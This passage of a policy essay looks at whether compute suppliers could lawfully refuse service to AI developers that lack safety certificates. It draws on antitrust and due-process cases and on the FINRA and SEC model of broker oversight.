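Companies routinely set conditions for their customers without a public mandate, and a supplier can fairly defend its own conditions on that basis when customers can go elsewhere. The defence is much weaker when the three main providers apply the same rule, because their decision then has much the same effect as a government licence. Conditions that customers can't avoid by switching providers are the most likely to work, but they also have the greatest need for public authority.

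Antitrust law does little to ensure fair procedures. The stationers' cooperative did not break the law merely by expelling a member without a hearing, and the dressmakers' boycott was illegal even though they had tribunals. Procedure matters more when companies exercise power under a statute. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private wires to a Texas securities dealer without giving him reasons or a hearing. The exchange had a legal duty to regulate its members, but the Court held that this duty could not excuse a boycott carried out so unfairly.

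AI regulation could borrow from the American system for overseeing stockbrokers. A private body, FINRA, writes rules for brokers and disciplines them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and hears appeals, and a broker who loses there can go to court. Congress could require compute suppliers to refuse developers that lacked a safety certificate, and let a developer challenge the loss of its certificate before a public agency. The suppliers would not need an agreement with each other, and none would have to judge a competitor's safety.

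A legal duty would not guarantee fairness. Large developers could still shape the standard to suit themselves, creating the moats Ferguson worries about, and a president could press the agency to favour an ally. Supervision also has to be active. North Carolina left the regulation of dentistry to a board made up mostly of practising dentists, which ordered cheaper teeth-whitening businesses to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied the board immunity from antitrust law because the state had not actively supervised it.

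A dangerous model may cause harm before an appeal is decided. A statute could let a supplier suspend service immediately in an emergency if an independent body reviewed the decision within days.
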